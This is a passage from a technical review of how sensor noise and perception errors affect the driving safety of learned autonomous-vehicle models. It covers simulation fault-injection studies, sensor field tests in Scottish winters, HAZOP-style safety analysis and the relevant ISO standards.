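Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that this does not solve the problem. They replaced the live camera images used by a planner called DrivoR with stored image data from earlier drives past the same place. The stored data contains the road layout but not the current traffic.

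| What the planner knows besides ego status | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 34.7 |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, memories work almost as well as current images. The car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver was already braking, and the planner drives cautiously where traffic is usually dense. Together, these are nearly always enough over four seconds. DrivoR may still use its cameras to react to traffic, but a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence that it does.

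A loss of one or two points on NAVSIM could mean either that a model tolerates corrupted images or that it makes little use of them. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs on this benchmark with nine simulated corruptions, none of which removes the image. Under blur and dimming, the existing models lost 1.1 to 7.2 points on average, and all but one lost less than the 2.6-point gap between memories and current images in the table. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

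On Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and starts each one from a standstill, the planner with memories falls far behind. But closed-loop testing alone may not expose a planner that makes little use of the camera. On HUGSIM, which is also closed-loop but has mostly straight routes, DrivoR scored 36.4 with cameras and 32.2 with memories. Löwens and colleagues therefore recommend adding road users who force the planner to react. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) takes a similar approach with recorded scenes, scoring safety against specific hazards and comparing each degraded scene with its undegraded version.

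*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) shows that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. The car may then follow the road even if the model did not find the way from the images.

### Withholding inputs and using prior knowledge

Training can also change what a model relies on. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images. This reduced its average drop in score under blur and darkness from 2.20 to 0.38 points without lowering its score on clean images. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly helped with image compression or random noise.

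A more direct remedy is to withhold the input the model relies on too much. The planner in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) has a separate branch that plans from the scene without ego status. For models with a camera and lidar, *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) adds a training penalty that stops one sensor from dominating when both work well.

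Withholding inputs has drawbacks. UniAD and VAD scored much worse on nuScenes without ego status, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to put it back. VaVAM had no speed data and still crashed, which shows that withholding speed does not guarantee that a model will use its images well. Withholding camera images instead could make the problem worse, because the model may learn to drive without them, much as one version of BEVFusion came to rely less on its cameras.

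Some reliance on prior knowledge is also right. A driver in thick fog depends more on knowing the road, and it is sensible for a planner to give less weight to a bad image, provided that it also slows down and gives clear images full weight. Löwens and colleagues note that other researchers already use data from earlier drives to improve road mapping when something blocks the view or conditions are poor.

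Such knowledge covers the road but not the traffic currently on it. When the simulator RealEngine added road users to NAVSIM scenes, DrivoR scored 53.8 with its cameras and 28.1 with memories alone.

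## When a perception error becomes a driving error: fault injection in simulation

When noise makes a model miss an object, whether the car drives dangerously depends on which object the model misses, when and for how long, and on how the planner reacts. Engineers study this with fault injection, in which they insert an error into a simulated car and observe how it drives. They can alter the camera image or directly alter the list of objects that the planner receives.

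### Why detection scores do not settle safety

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. Each half second in which the software has lost the obstacle adds 10 metres, because the car keeps its speed. If the detector loses a stationary car 40 metres ahead, braking must therefore begin within about 0.57 seconds to avoid a collision.

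| Detection lost for | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40 m | stops 11 m short |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 m | stops 1 m short |
| 1 second | 20 m | hits the car at 39 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 10 m | hits the car at 58 km/h |

If the detector loses the same car at 80 metres, even for 1.5 seconds, 50 metres still remain, which is plenty. Recall is the same in both cases, and it counts a parked car on the far side of the road as much as the car ahead.

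Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, add that scores based on overlap ignore the direction of an error. If a detector places a car 4.5 metres long half a metre too near or half a metre too far away, the reported and true outlines overlap by 80% either way. The first error makes the planner stop early, while the second reduces its safety margin by half a metre. Planners also differ in which errors they handle well, and one may cope with false positives but not with misclassified objects. A score calculated from the detector alone therefore cannot show whether the self-driving car is safe.

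### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so she was roughly 110 metres away, almost four times the braking distance.

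The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her movement history and predicted her path afresh, so it failed to recognise in time that she was crossing in front of the car. Molloy and McDermid cite the crash to show how a wrong classification can lead to a wrong prediction of where someone will be.

The NTSB's probable cause for the crash was that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road, although Piazzoni and colleagues call a perception error the leading cause. The NTSB did not find that sensor noise caused the crash, but noise that made a classification fluctuate could affect such a planner in the same way, even if the detector never lost the object.

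### Camera failures in a simulated car

In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2023) examined how each part of a camera can fail and how the failure affects the image. Their list overlaps with the camera noise factors described earlier but also includes breakdowns such as a broken lens. They simulated the failures in 130 configurations, applied each to about 500 street images, and ran six detectors on the results. Four use one camera and two use a stereo pair, in which only one camera failed.

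Up to 500 dead pixels lowered average precision by at most about four points. Flare lowered it much more, from 87% to 60% for the least affected single-camera detector and from 89% to 57% for the most affected. The stereo detectors lost at most 13 points, probably because the second camera partly compensated.

The researchers then applied 17 of the configurations to a car in the CARLA simulator. The car's learned model receives the front camera's image and the car's speed, and marks five points in the image for the car to drive through. A conventional controller then steers, accelerates and brakes. The researchers tested each configuration in 150 runs, divided equally between straight roads, single turns and longer routes, in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Including the runs on clean images, the total was 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run failed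 if the car collided or took too long.

On clean images, the car collided four times in 150 runs. One dead pixel (five collisions) and faint banding (six) made little difference. Black images, strong blur, unfiltered noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. Most collisions happened in turns, while on straight roads the car could generally still avoid a vehicle in front. In a few runs, the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again.

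Some runs on straight roads succeeded even with black images, because the car drove blindly ahead and met nothing.

Blur and noise were among the most harmful failures even though the model had been trained on blurred and noisy images, perhaps because the test used stronger versions. Ceccarelli and Secci left flare out of the driving test because it depends on the sun's position and the car's movement. The experiment therefore shows that flare harms detection, but not how often it leads to a collision.

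### The same disturbance in two simulators

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) also tested both perception and driving. For perception, they used SegFormer, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, on computer-generated street scenes. For driving, they used DAVE-2, a small network that converts a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. They trained and tested DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator and in Donkey Car, which simulates a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car.

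They applied more than 30 kinds of disturbance to the images, each at five strengths. The strongest was the highest at which a person could still understand the scene. In the driving test, the software had to alter each frame within 33 milliseconds to keep up with the simulation, which ruled out one type of blur that took 96 milliseconds. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each strength, or 50 drives per disturbance. In the table, overlap is the average agreement between SegFormer's labels and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect.

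| Disturbance | SegFormer's overlap | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Black patches | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise harms SegFormer the most but hardly affects the driving, while snow barely affects SegFormer but causes 70% of the drives in Udacity to fail. The mismatch is partly because the two networks and their tasks differ. A lane-keeping network mainly needs to follow the road, which may still be visible when small objects are lost in the noise. The result is still a reason not to use one network's perception score to predict how another will drive.

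The differences between the simulators are just as large. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute them to how the simulated cars move. Udacity models the grip of the wheels, while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from the commands. The two copies of DAVE-2 were also trained on different images, so differences between the networks could also contribute.

Success rates also hide poor driving. In the Udacity simulator, the researchers measured how much the car wandered in its lane during successful drives, as a percentage of lane width. Gaussian noise raised this figure from 2.8% to 44.8%, although the car still completed 86% of the drives.

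Further training on disturbed images improved driving in Udacity's own simulated weather, which those images did not include. The success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear weather, so some of the gain may come from the extra roads in the new training data. The study did not test a network given the same extra training on clean images. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is doubtful because the paper counts only seven failures on the 15 roads before the extra training.

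### Recognising a stop sign in time

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, relates perception to stopping distance. The researchers simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), ran five public detectors on its camera images, and calculated the mean and spread of the detectors' confidence at each distance. With one second to react on dry asphalt, the car needs about 25.5 metres to stop. It passes if the mean confidence reaches 0.75 by that distance and stays at least that high.

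This is a strict test, because any confidence below 0.20 counts as zero. If four detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.90 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 0.72 and the car fails.

The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's position, and hid or altered the sign in some scenarios. The first set had 972 scenarios and the second had 1,056. In clear weather with a fully visible sign, the car passed easily. Among the weather settings, fog and low light did the most harm.

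Four of the published examples use the same parked ambulance, which partly hides the sign, so they allow a rough comparison.

| Conditions | Distance at which mean confidence reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day | about 13.5 m |
| Rain at night | about 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain, fog and darkness | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance caused most of the delay, and the bad weather added only one or two metres. Rain at night also made recognition less stable. Mean confidence reached 0.68 at 16.5 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later before recovering. A planner that had begun to brake for the sign might have stopped braking.

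The pass mark is too lenient for the rainy scenarios because Vassilev and colleagues use the dry-road distance throughout. Their own formula gives a distance of about 51 metres for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A car that recognised the sign at 30 metres would pass the test but could not stop in time on such a road. One "sun glare" example is also questionable because it places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the paper elsewhere treats as night.

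The team also made two drives in a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign and a human driver in control. At 10 mph, the mean confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, then recovered just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was already within its stopping distance of 19 metres.

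The second drive shows a limit of using disagreement between models as a warning. The five detectors agreed almost perfectly at 19 metres because none of them reported the sign. Their outputs would have looked much the same on a road with no stop sign, so a degradation detection function that monitored only their disagreement would have given no warning.

### Perception error models

Simulating a realistic camera or lidar takes a lot of computing power, and the result may still differ from real sensor data. A perception error model avoids both problems by replacing the sensors and the learned perception model with a statistical description of their errors. The simulator supplies the true list of objects, the error model removes or shifts some of them, and the planner receives the altered list.

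Piazzoni and colleagues built such models from nuScenes, the real recordings used in the corruption benchmark. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the recordings and compared its output with the labelled objects. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility in each. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated how likely the software is to lose a detected object, how likely to find a missed one, and how far off its reported distance and direction are.

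Separate probabilities for losing and finding an object let the model reproduce long gaps in detection. Suppose the software has a 5% chance of losing a detected object and a 20% chance of finding a missed one in each half-second step. In the long run, it detects the object 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, of the time, and the average gap lasts five steps, or 2.5 seconds. If the chances are 20% and 80% instead, it still detects the object 80% of the time, but the average gap lasts 0.625 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 50 metres during the longer gap and 12.5 metres during the shorter one.

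The researchers made three error models, one for a front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They tested each with Apollo's planner in three situations, with 500 runs per combination. The table shows how often the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they treat as a collision.

| Situation | Camera alone | Lidar alone | All sensors |
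|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did. The car failed because the camera model misplaced the pedestrian so badly that the planner did not predict the collision. Judged by detection rate alone, the two models would have seemed similarly safe. The third situation was safer for the camera model than the first because the slow vehicle made the car drive more slowly.

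These results apply only to one version of Apollo with a single front camera, not to camera-only driving in general. The error models never add false objects, so they cannot reproduce the unexpected braking that false positives cause. They also do not distinguish between clear and bad weather. To study sensor noise, an engineer would need enough labelled recordings to fit a separate model for each condition. The labels would also need to be more frequent than in nuScenes, which has only two labelled moments per second and so provides little information about flickers shorter than half a second.

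### Injected hallucinations

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) also alter the information that reaches the planner, but they choose the errors, which they call hallucinations, instead of estimating them from recordings. They can therefore add phantom vehicles and test errors whose cause nobody has yet studied.

In their simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street between five cars that have right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. The planner looks for a gap and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The team completed 8,695 runs without injected errors and 9,661 runs in which an error could be injected, with a probability between 1% and 50%. All runs included some ordinary sensor error.

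Collisions occurred in about 1% of the runs without injected errors and in 3% to 4% of the runs with them. The table compares the odds of a collision for each type of error with the odds when no error was injected.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle missing | 5.2 | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| A blind region | 4.9 | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| Vehicles shifted in direction | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.3 |
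| A phantom vehicle | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Vehicles at the wrong distance | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The effects varied widely around these averages. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A crossing car at 54 km/h travels about 9 metres in 0.58 seconds, which is roughly the average closest distance between the vehicles in the runs without errors. A shift of 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while shifts to the left made no significant difference. Errors affecting the first crossing car raised the odds sixfold, but errors affecting the third lowered them to about a quarter. These results depend on the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic.

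The odds of a collision were 3.9 times those without errors when errors lasted for the whole run, and 2.3 times when they were intermittent. The odds also rose with the probability of an error, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.5 times at 50%. This pattern makes it more credible that the errors caused the collisions.

The study's other main result is less credible. Nascimento and colleagues report that persistent errors reduced the average closest distance between vehicles by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. But an error occurred in only about 18% of the runs in that group, the average of the five probabilities. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in all those runs, the average would have dropped by only about 1.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the timing of the simulation when the injection software was switched on.

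### Speed against realism

Both methods are fast because they do not generate sensor data or run a perception network. Nascimento and colleagues ran their simulations on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. But the errors are only as realistic as the rules that produce them. Simulating a missed car shows what happens after the miss, but not how often glare or rain would cause one.

To estimate the risk, an engineer needs both the probability of a perception error and the probability that the error leads to a collision. Suppose glare hides a stopped car for one second in 1 of 200 approaches, and such a gap leads to a collision in 1 of 10 cases. The risk is then 1 in 2,000 approaches. Detector tests can help estimate the first probability and injected errors the second, but multiplying them makes sense only if the injected gap resembles the real one in length and timing. Injecting errors this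 way also requires a list of objects to alter, so testers of end-to-end models have to alter the images instead.

### From the simulator to the road

None of these studies reproduced a simulated driving failure in a real car. The stop-sign study came closest, with two drives that showed similar late and unstable recognition, but the disturbance was a person in front of the sign rather than noise or weather. Failure rates also differed greatly between Udacity and Donkey Car, so simulated rates are unlikely to match the rate on the road.

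The simulations may overstate the danger because most use public models, simple planners and few sensors, whereas a production car may track objects for longer and slow down when its view is poor. They may also understate it because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, CARLA simplifies weather and its camera images lack the motion blur of a real camera at speed.

Stopping-distance calculations apply to real cars as long as the assumed speed and braking are right. A long detection gap near an obstacle is also probably more dangerous than a short one far away, whatever the simulator. Simulated collision rates transfer much less well to real cars, because they depend on the planner, the traffic and the chosen errors. Comparing two versions of the same software in one simulator is more reliable than using either version's collision rate to predict how often real cars will crash.

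Checking simulated sensor data against field recordings, as a later section describes, can make the data more realistic, but it does not guarantee that the simulated car will drive realistically. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that an error model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. They note that checking this properly for a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests, which would also have to confirm that the simulated car brakes and steers like the real one.

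## Testing sensors and learned models together: Sim4CAMSens, safety analysis and standards

Simulators and error models depend on measurements of real sensors in real weather, which take a long time to collect. Sim4CAMSens, a government-funded British project that ran from 2023 to June 2025, set out to provide these measurements. According to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026), the project developed methods to quantify and simulate how cameras, radar and lidar perform under all conditions.

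Claytex, a simulation company, led the project and built sensor models with rFpro, which makes driving simulators. Claytex, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the University of Warwick's engineering department WMG, and a British centre for semiconductor technology ran tests. Oxford RF developed a radar, and the engineering firm Syselek devised a method for deciding how closely a simulation has to match reality. AESIN, an automotive electronics network, publicised the results.

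### Two winters in Scotland

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) already had weather data from Cardington in southern England. *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (Met Office and NPL, 2024) describes about two years of measurements there with cameras, lidars and radars. But Cardington gets little snow, so Claytex set up a test range in Scotland.

The sensors and their targets stayed still so that only the weather changed. TechWorks' *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* (2025) explains that the team first recorded each target in dry air with visibility above 2 kilometres. They compared this reference with recordings in rain, snow and fog, and recorded the reference again after the bad weather to limit the influence of temperature and humidity. A disdrometer recorded how heavy the rain or snow was by measuring the size and speed of falling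 drops and flakes.

TechWorks' *Modelling, Simulation and Testing of automotive perception sensors* (2026) lists the equipment for the first winter, which included lidars at three wavelengths and cameras with three types of chip. Most of the sensors sat in a heated housing behind clear plastic windows. Four lidars and a thermal camera hung underneath, where rain and snow could not settle on them, so any change in their data came from the air and not from drops on the sensor. The figures below come mainly from Claytex's *Sim4CAMSens*, which describes the second winter.

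| | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 3 months | 5 months |
| Sensors | 15 | 17 |
| Length of the range | 80 m | 200 m |
| Snowfall | 16 hours | 52 hours |
| Data | 40 TB | over 90 TB |

In the second winter, each sensor recorded for 30 seconds every five minutes, so the 52 hours of snow gave about 5 hours of recordings per sensor. The targets included road signs, reflectors, a picture of a Range Rover at 200 metres and a pedestrian dummy of the kind used to test automatic braking.

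These recordings would also suit testing a learned model. An engineer could run a detector on the recordings of the dummy in clear air and in snow, and attribute any difference in its output to the weather, because nothing else in the scene had changed. None of the project's public summaries describes such a test, and with so few targets, an engineer could learn little from it about ordinary traffic.

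### What the lidar tests found

The most detailed public results are for lidar. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* (2026) analysed 30 seconds of data from heavy snow in February 2024. On average, the recorded points were closer and the echoes weaker. The echoes also varied less in strength, which could make it harder to tell objects apart. A 1,550-nanometre lidar seemed to be affected more than a 905-nanometre one. Water absorbs the longer wavelength more strongly, but the two lidars may also have differed in other ways.

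TechWorks takes the shorter average distance as evidence that the lidar's maximum range falls in snow. The range probably does fall, but the average alone does not show it. If snowflakes 5 metres away replace a fifth of the points from targets 50 metres away, the average distance falls from 50 to 41 metres, even though the lidar still detects the targets. How well a learned model copes with that loss depends on which points remain and whether it mistakes the snowflakes for an object.

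In laboratory tests of the lidar alone, the team studied effects that the field site was designed to exclude. For TechWorks' *LiDAR noise factor testing* (2026), the team put drops of clear and muddy water directly on the lidars and measured how the point cloud deteriorated. For TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar*, they let ice form on targets in a cold chamber, because ice can weaken the echo and thin out the point cloud.

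Claytex and Oxford RF checked that simulated radar data worked with the real sensor's signal processing code. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) covers winter data from the different sensor types and reviews standards for object detection, but its public summary gives no results for cameras or radar.

Cenex Expo's *Sim4CAMSens project launches Final Report* overstates the results when it says that the tests "identified and quantified all the noise factors that impact sensor performance", since even the Warwick researchers' list of 30 camera factors is incomplete. After the second winter, Claytex still had to organise 130 terabytes of data before it could separate the effects of different kinds of weather.

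### The York guidewords

Field tests cover only the weather that occurs while the equipment is running. A safety analysis starts from the errors that could make a car dangerous and works back to their causes. Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, adapted HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method the chemical industry developed to examine flows through pipes. A chemical engineer takes a quantity such as pressure and asks what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. In the York version, the quantity is something the car perceives, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead.

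The table gives the main guidewords. All the examples except the one for "less" are from Molloy and McDermid.

| Guideword | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | a relevant object is missed | pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
| More | too many objects | joints in concrete taken for painted lines on a taxiway |
| Less | too few objects | five people at a crossing reported as three |
| As well as | an object that is not there | a cloud displayed as a lorry in a Tesla |
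| Other than | the wrong class | the moon taken for an amber traffic light |
| Late | recognition too late for a safe response | Uber's software at Tempe, 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | an object or its class comes and goes | the same software, which kept reclassifying the pedestrian |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the original HAZOP guidewords because of malfunctions in real cars. The word also fits the effect of flashing emergency lights.

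Only some errors are hazards. The cloud would probably disappear from the display as the Tesla drove on, but a car that slows for the moon could be hit from behind. The analyst therefore applies the guidewords to a specific driving task on a specific type of road and records the result in a table with nine columns. Molloy and McDermid did this for camera-based lane centring, among other functions. The row below, set out vertically, is a new example for low sun.

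| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | lane centring with a camera |
| Parameter | position of the lane markings |
| Guideword | no |
| Deviation | the model reports no markings, although they are there |
| Situation | motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres, 108 km/h, sun low ahead |
| Hazard | the car drives straight on and leaves its lane |
| Consequences | collision with a barrier or a vehicle in the next lane |
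| Causes | saturated pixels, flare, sunlight reflected off a wet road, too few low-sun images in training |
| Derived safety requirements | recognise the loss at once, keep following the last known curve, check it against a map, slow down and warn the driver |

At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, the bend in this row requires a sideways acceleration of 30²/500, or 1.8 metres per second squared, well within the limit of 3 that Molloy and McDermid quote from the UN steering regulation. If the car goes straight on, it moves about ½ × 1.8 × *t*² metres from the centre of the lane in *t* seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the marking after just under one second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would be too late even if the warning came immediately, so the car has to keep itself in the lane until the driver responds.

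"Other than" gives a worse case, in which low sun lights up a strip of tar in the road and the model takes it for a lane marking. The car then has a false lane to follow, so it may not issue a warning.

Molloy and McDermid list "unrecognised sensor failure" as a separate kind of perception failure, where the system does not notice that a sensor or its data has become unreliable. Cars on sale have shown this weakness. When AAA sprayed water at the windscreen in front of the camera in tests, no car warned that its performance had suffered, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

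One remedy is for the sensor to monitor its own noise. Rain and fog change the statistics of the light scattered back into a lidar, and the car could respond by slowing down or relying more on another sensor. Identifying the cause is harder. Morales and Habibi (2025), in *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, trained a network to recognise the type and level of simulated noise, and it was right 54.4% of the time. But a warning may only require recognising that the data are poor.

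Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would find these errors without guidewords, and reply that the errors have still reached cars on the road. The method identifies possible errors but does not estimate how often they occur. It also treats each type of sensor separately and leaves out failures that affect several parts of the system at once. Because the guidewords describe wrong outputs, they are unlikely to expose a model that does not use its camera data but is usually right anyway.

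### Turning noise factors into requirements

The guidewords do not specify how much dirt, glare or vibration a model has to withstand. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose setting these levels with situation coverage, which divides the possible conditions into a grid. They have not yet run a model or measured how much of the grid any existing set of tests covers.

Each row of the grid is a combination of camera noise factors, limited to those that change the brightness or position of pixels. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach a performance requirement to each row. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify all pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in a given row. The first row has no degradation, and the last has a misplaced, scratched and dirty camera, among other problems.

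The grid combines factors only within each of the five groups, so it has 252 rows in total instead of 81 million. This is manageable, but it leaves out important cases. A scratched lens belongs to "usage", saturated pixels to "environment" and windscreen distortion to "system interaction", so no row describes a car that drives into low sun with a scratched lens behind a curved windscreen. The two largest groups have 72 and 108 rows, and each test can include only one row from each, so covering every pairing of rows from different groups would take at least 72 × 108 = 7,776 tests.

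A tester needs about 3,000 independent encounters per row, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Testing all 252 rows would take about 756,000 encounters for this requirement alone. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave for future work the question of which rows matter most.

The states also need physical definitions. In one example, a "low" level of scratching is one the model can tolerate, and a "high" level is one that impairs object detection. A test at the low level would prove nothing, because the model passes by definition. Defining the levels by a physical measure, such as the share of the lens that the scratches cover, would avoid this.

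### What the standards require

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken circuit or a programming error. But the sun can still blind a camera that works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers must look for design weaknesses and for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They must then reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. They set their own criteria for how much risk may remain.

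Shahbeigi and colleagues object that existing frameworks, including ISO 21448, recognise the importance of robustness but give no practical, systematic way to identify the full range of degraded conditions. ISO 34502, also from 2022, partly provides one for automated driving from Level 3 upwards. It divides the disturbances that a test should include into those of perception, traffic and vehicle control. Testers derive the perception disturbances from the physics of each sensor by asking what could weaken the wanted signal or add an unwanted one. For a radar, these would include a guard rail that reflects the signal and creates a ghost.

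ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the learned model, the quality of its training and test data, and monitoring after release. It treats an inadequate output as a source of risk even if nothing is broken. Other AI standards are in preparation, but Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* notes that they are not specific to driving.

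As published, none of these three documents sets a numerical pass mark for a learned model under a stated level of noise. The IEEE and German test methods for cameras and lidar, which cover only the sensor's output, do not set one either. ISO 11010-2, which classifies simulation models of sensors so that engineers can select and compare them, had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO. AESIN's *Roadmaps and Standards Landscape of Perception Sensors and Simulation* (2026) still lists a lack of standardisation among the field's main challenges.

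A good reason not to set a universal pass mark is that vehicles differ in speed and sensors. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 in fog may be acceptable in a shuttle that travels at 15 km/h and also has lidar, but not in a car that relies on cameras at 100 km/h. Developers could also train a model on the exact noise in the test, as has already happened with a public benchmark. But without any common mark, a regulator has to judge each developer's limits separately, and buyers cannot compare cars.

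Crash-avoidance ratings may partly fill this gap. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, has added "robustness layers" to its 2026 protocol to bring the standard tests closer to real driving. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* compares sensor perception with and without each layer. A rating of the whole car cannot isolate the learned model, but it does not depend on limits the carmaker has chosen.

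### Is the interaction under-assessed?

Researchers have run dozens of public detectors on simulated noise, so the effect of noise on the rest of the system is hardly a neglected subject. Some researchers still say that too few people study it. Morales and Habibi write that few projects try to make detection and tracking more robust to sensor failures. *Collaborative Approach to Sensor Perception Modelling (SENSI)* (Assadi and Kovaceva, 2025) states that most simulation and evaluation frameworks still assume perfect perception. Both papers introduce a remedy, so these researchers have a reason to stress the gap.

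*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tests the model with simulated sensor blockage. Blocking the cameras lowered mAP from 35.6 to 20.9 when the model used only cameras, but from 68.5 to 65.7 when it also used lidar. Blocking the lidar lowered the mAP of the camera-lidar model from 68.5 to 50.1. This agrees with other evidence that BEVFusion relies mainly on lidar.

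Few tests use natural noise, measure it, and run a learned model on the same data. *Automated Vehicle Perception Sensor Evaluation in Real-World Weather Conditions* comes close. The researchers recorded a target vehicle at up to 175 metres on one clear, one rainy and one snowy day. The power returned to the lidar fell by 22% in rain and 29% in snow. They ran YOLOv5 on the camera images, and its confidence did not fall in the rain or snow, which were mild. But they used a learned model to judge only the camera, not the lidar, so the results do not show how a given loss of signal affects detection with either sensor.

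| Test | Source of the noise | What the testers measured | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim4CAMSens, field | real snow | distance and strength of lidar echoes | no |
| Sim4CAMSens, laboratory | water on the lidar, ice on targets | changes in the point cloud | no |
| Three-day weather test, lidar | real rain and snow | number and power of lidar echoes | no |
| Three-day weather test, camera | real rain and snow | confidence and errors of YOLOv5 | yes |
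| BEVFusion occlusion study | simulation | mAP | yes |

The mathematics for combining the two kinds of test is simple. Gamage and Donzella treat the sensor as a function *S* that turns the true scene and a setting *r*, such as the field of view, into a measurement. A detection function *D* turns the measurement into a list of objects, and the engineer looks for the value of *r* that gives the smallest error. If *r* is fixed and the noise level varies, the same calculation gives the detector's error as a function of noise. Obtaining recordings of the same scene at known noise levels is difficult. The EU's ROADVIEW project should help because, according to CORDIS, it has produced paired recordings in harsh weather and validated noise models for several types of sensor.

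Carmakers may already have such results. They own the raw data and the models, and the US regulator has asked Tesla about test sets for glare, fog and dust, which suggests that it expects the company to have some. But knowledge does not seem to pass easily between companies. In 2020, the National Physical Laboratory found that manufacturers' reluctance to share sensor data prevented others from modelling and validating the sensors. It also reported anecdotal evidence that suppliers did not understand their sensors' limits well enough to explain them to carmakers. Practice may have improved since then.

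Public evidence about production cars therefore supports the claim that the interaction is under-assessed. No published test appears to give the error rate of a production car's learned model at several measured levels of natural noise. Whether the claim also holds for companies' internal testing is unknown. The Sim4CAMSens partners evidently see more work to do, since the objectives of their follow-on project, Sim4CAMSens 2, include "investigating the impact of noise on perception systems", according to Zenzic. The project will also advise Britain's vehicle approval and driving standards agencies on what makes a simulation credible.

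## Tests that would show whether a model tolerates, is misled by or disregards its sensors

An engineer with a car's learned model and recordings from its sensors can tell the three behaviours apart with a series of six tests. Researchers have tried parts of all six, mostly on public models. Four tests need only recordings and computing time. The other two, which compare simulated with real noise and check the warning system, also need actual bad weather.

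### Raising the noise in steps

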